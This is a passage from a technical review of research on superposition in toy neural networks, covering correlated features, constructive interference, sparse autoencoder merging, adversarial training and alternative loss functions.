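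The third row has too many features for antipodal pairs. Features from the same set then end up close together, where what each one leaks into the other at least has the right sign. Elhage and colleagues found that such pairs merge one by one as density rises. No pairs had merged below a density of about 0.05, and all three had merged above about 0.25. At the highest densities, the solution matched principal component analysis.

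According to Toy Models of Superposition, correlated features are preferably placed at right angles, otherwise side by side, and merged if there is too little room. The first cross term leads to the same order, since a correlated neighbour helps a feature only if the network doesn't already reconstruct that feature in full. In a larger network with two sets of ten features and ten hidden dimensions, each set formed its own nearly orthogonal basis, and the overlaps were between features from different sets.

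### Constructive interference

Prieto and colleagues argue that most work on superposition treats interference as noise to be filtered out, and that this misses what happens in realistic data. They rearrange the reconstruction to isolate the interference at output i. For a linear network and centred features, it is

interference = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i − ε_i

where ε_i is the remaining error. If the covariance matrix has rank m or less, the m principal components that the best linear network keeps contain all of the variance, so ε_i is zero and the interference equals (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i. It supplies exactly the part of the feature that the feature's own vector does not return. Prieto and colleagues call interference constructive when it reinforces the signal in this way.

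The merged pair only partly meets the condition, because its covariance has rank 2 and the network has one dimension. This leaves an error of half the difference between the two features' activities. If the features always had the same value, the rank would be 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect. Real data are also only approximately low-rank, and a ReLU with a negative bias can then suppress some of the remaining error.

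To see when a ReLU network uses constructive interference, Prieto and colleagues generated twelve binary features arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. Each input has a position on the circle, and features near that position are likely to be active. With the default settings in the paper's appendix, an average of about four features are active per input. Two features on opposite sides of the circle are both active on about 0.5% of inputs, compared with 13% if they were independent.

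With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in the same circle as a linear network. With six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs instead. With twelve, every feature had its own dimension.

The switch at six dimensions fits the limit derived from L_1, although the paper does not make this connection. Six dimensions are the fewest that can hold twelve features without positive overlaps. With fewer dimensions, storing all twelve features requires some positive overlap, and the circle puts it between features that are active together.

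Weight decay penalises squared vector lengths, which favours the circle. Filtering interference requires vectors of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of stored features. For a network that projects onto m principal components, the total is only m. In the two-feature example, the total is 2 for the antipodal pair and 1 for the merged pair. If the lengths stay fixed and the density is 0.1, a penalty of 0.01 per unit of squared length lowers the joint activity above which merging gives the lower loss from 57% to 40%.

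### Constructive interference in text

The same paper also reports experiments on real text, where each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. With 200 hidden dimensions, the feature vectors of related words, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The vectors of the twelve months formed a circle, as they do in some language models. No two of these vectors were at right angles, but a linear decoder still recovered the months, explaining 98% of their variance.

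Inputs with one active feature can be misleading when features are correlated, as with words connected with the Beatles. When "Beatles" is the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructs it, so the feature would count as missing under L_1. On real text, however, the network explains more than half of the feature's variance. The surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles". When those words appear without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU prevent a false response in its output.

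In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words reasonably well. Prieto and colleagues count these words as using linear superposition, their term for overlapping features that a linear decoder can recover. But a linear decoder also recovers features that have almost a dimension each, and frequent words are the most likely to have one, so this result alone doesn't establish superposition. Words can also cluster by meaning even when the network represents them poorly, as those with less than 30% of their variance explained did. The paper gives no general rule for when a network uses constructive interference rather than filtering.

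It attributes the contrast with the earlier experiments to how the variance is spread. For a rare correlated pair, the difference between the two activities has one seventh of the variance of their sum, so dropping it would add too much loss. Dropping it would also make the two features indistinguishable, whereas features on the circle of months remain distinguishable because each has its own angle.

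Squared error also rewards merging features in sparse autoencoders, which researchers train on a network's activity to recover its features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) considers an autoencoder with a single unit and two features, where the second feature occurs only with the first. The loss is lowest when the unit points between the first feature and the sum of the two. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves a similar result for autoencoders that are allowed to use too few units per input. When two features occur together with equal strength, a unit halfway between them can reconstruct both perfectly, so the loss rewards a direction that corresponds to neither.

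### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Adversarial training keeps the squared error but changes the inputs. An attacker adds a small perturbation to each input, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network learns to withstand it. If the perturbation has length ε, it can shift output i, before the ReLU, by at most

ε √(Σ_j A_ij²) = ε‖W_i‖² / √C_i

For vectors of length 1, this is ε for a feature with its own dimension, 1.41ε for a member of an antipodal pair, and 2.24ε for a feature with a fifth of a dimension. A feature's capacity therefore also determines how vulnerable it is to attack.

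Sparsity no longer keeps the loss from interference small, because an attacker can activate many features at once, even if they are rarely active together by chance. The experiments usually set ε to 10% of the average input length. When many features are active on a typical input, this makes ε² roughly proportional to p. The loss from omitting a rare feature is also roughly proportional to p, whereas the loss from chance collisions is proportional to p².

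Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition appeared. They also briefly tried adversarial training, and needed attacks of 80% of the input length to remove superposition entirely. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones, and in the pair of networks compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice the average interference. The features that remained kept a similar geometry. Gorton and Lewis offer the intuition, without deriving it, that ordinary training minimises average interference while adversarial training minimises worst-case interference.

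*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested which features a network drops, using the same network size and training mix at sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. When all features were the same size, adversarial training dropped more of them than ordinary training did at every sparsity. Elimadi then multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the strong ones robust and the weak ones non-robust. With these features, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsities, while ordinary training dropped none at 0.88 and 0.90.

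Elimadi gives two reasons, which he calls conceptual. An attack can easily overturn a weak feature, and each overturned feature adds to the loss. Weak features also interfere with others in ways that increase the loss.

The first reason is plausible, but the experiment can't separate features that are easy to attack from features that hardly matter. The attack size depends almost entirely on the strong features and is about 0.9 to 1.3, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2. Scaling a feature also changes its importance, since the loss from omitting it grows with the square of its size. At a sparsity of 0.9, omitting all 70 weak features adds about 0.23 to the loss, while omitting a single strong one adds about 2.9. Raising the weak features' importance by a factor of 900 would remove this confound.

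The count of dropped features also depends on the cutoff. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped only if its vector is shorter than 0.01, and a vector of that length reproduces only one ten-thousandth of the feature's value. Some features that ordinary training "kept" may be barely represented. Adversarial training favors removing even these small vectors, because an attack can perturb any input with a non-zero vector to change the output.

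The evidence for the second reason is weaker. Elimadi adds up each feature's overlaps, finds totals near −1 for the features that remain, and takes this as evidence of antipodal pairs. But every vector in a group of unit vectors that sums to zero has a total of −1, so triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons give the same result. For the dropped features, he first scales the vectors to length 1, so their totals describe the directions of vectors that have almost no effect.

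Adversarial training increases the loss from interference, but it also reduces the benefit of representing a feature at all. The target in Elimadi's experiment is the clean input, so even a feature with its own dimension passes the perturbation on to its output, and only omitted features avoid this. We would therefore expect fewer stored features even if interference were no worse than before.

### Scoring one output

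*Alternative Models of Superposition*, a LessWrong post by Roe and Goldstein, changes the loss. Its network has 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU. Each input has one target feature, with a value between 0 and 1. Every other feature is present with probability p, at a value between 0 and 0.1. The loss is the squared error at the target feature's output only.

To test the network, they activated one feature at a time and checked whether that feature's output was the largest. It was for 31 of the 100 features at p = 0.95, and for more than 50 at p = 0. In the post, they report spending about 30 hours on the work and say they are not confident in the findings.

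The split still holds exactly for this loss, with new weights. With the best bias, the average squared error for target t is

(1/12)(1 − ‖W_t‖²)² + v Σ_{j≠t} (W_t·W_j)²

where v is the variance of a non-target feature, about 0.0009 at p = 0.95. The feature-benefit term now has about 92 times the weight of the interference term, instead of the same weight. As a result, 100 vectors spread evenly around a circle and shortened to a squared length of 0.65 have an average loss of about 0.029. Storing two features and dropping the rest gives 0.082. A linear network can therefore gain from superposition under squared error, provided that the loss ignores most of the interference.

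The even spacing also explains the modest test results. Neighbours on the circle are 3.6 degrees apart, so a vector only 0.2% longer than its neighbour is enough to produce the larger output when the neighbour's feature is active.

One commenter said that the restricted loss "feels like cheating", because under an ordinary reconstruction loss the adjacent features would respond falsely. Another had tried similar losses and found that ignoring inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy. The post's author agreed that selecting the target is what makes the experiment work, but thought that real networks might have effective ways of handling a lot of interference.

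The case p = 0 supports the objection. The interference term vanishes, so any 100 vectors of length 1 have zero loss, even if they all point in the same direction. A single hidden dimension would be enough, because the network can copy one number to every output without indicating which feature it belongs to. Under the ordinary linear loss, with vectors of length 1 on the evenly spaced circle, one fully active feature would cause a total squared error of 49 at the other outputs, compared with an error of 1 for not storing it.

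Roe and Goldstein chose their loss partly because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, uses only the probability of the correct class. That probability still depends on every output, because the class probabilities must sum to 1. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained linear networks with cross-entropy. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network must pick the class with the most evidence. The networks reached over 95% accuracy with more classes than dimensions, for example six classes in two dimensions.

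The split doesn't describe a classification loss, because an inactive output only has to be lower than the correct one, not zero, and the vectors don't need a particular length. If the correct output is 1 and another is 0.5, the classification is correct, but squared error still penalises the 0.5. Lengthening all the vectors makes the correct class even more probable, whereas squared error would penalise outputs that are too large.

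Interference still influences the arrangement. When Stevinson and colleagues linked the inputs of two classes so that they were active together, the network placed those classes at right angles, as the reconstruction networks did with correlated pairs. Overlap also still makes the network vulnerable to attack. Perturbations found by gradient search matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the vectors were orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attempts changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer.
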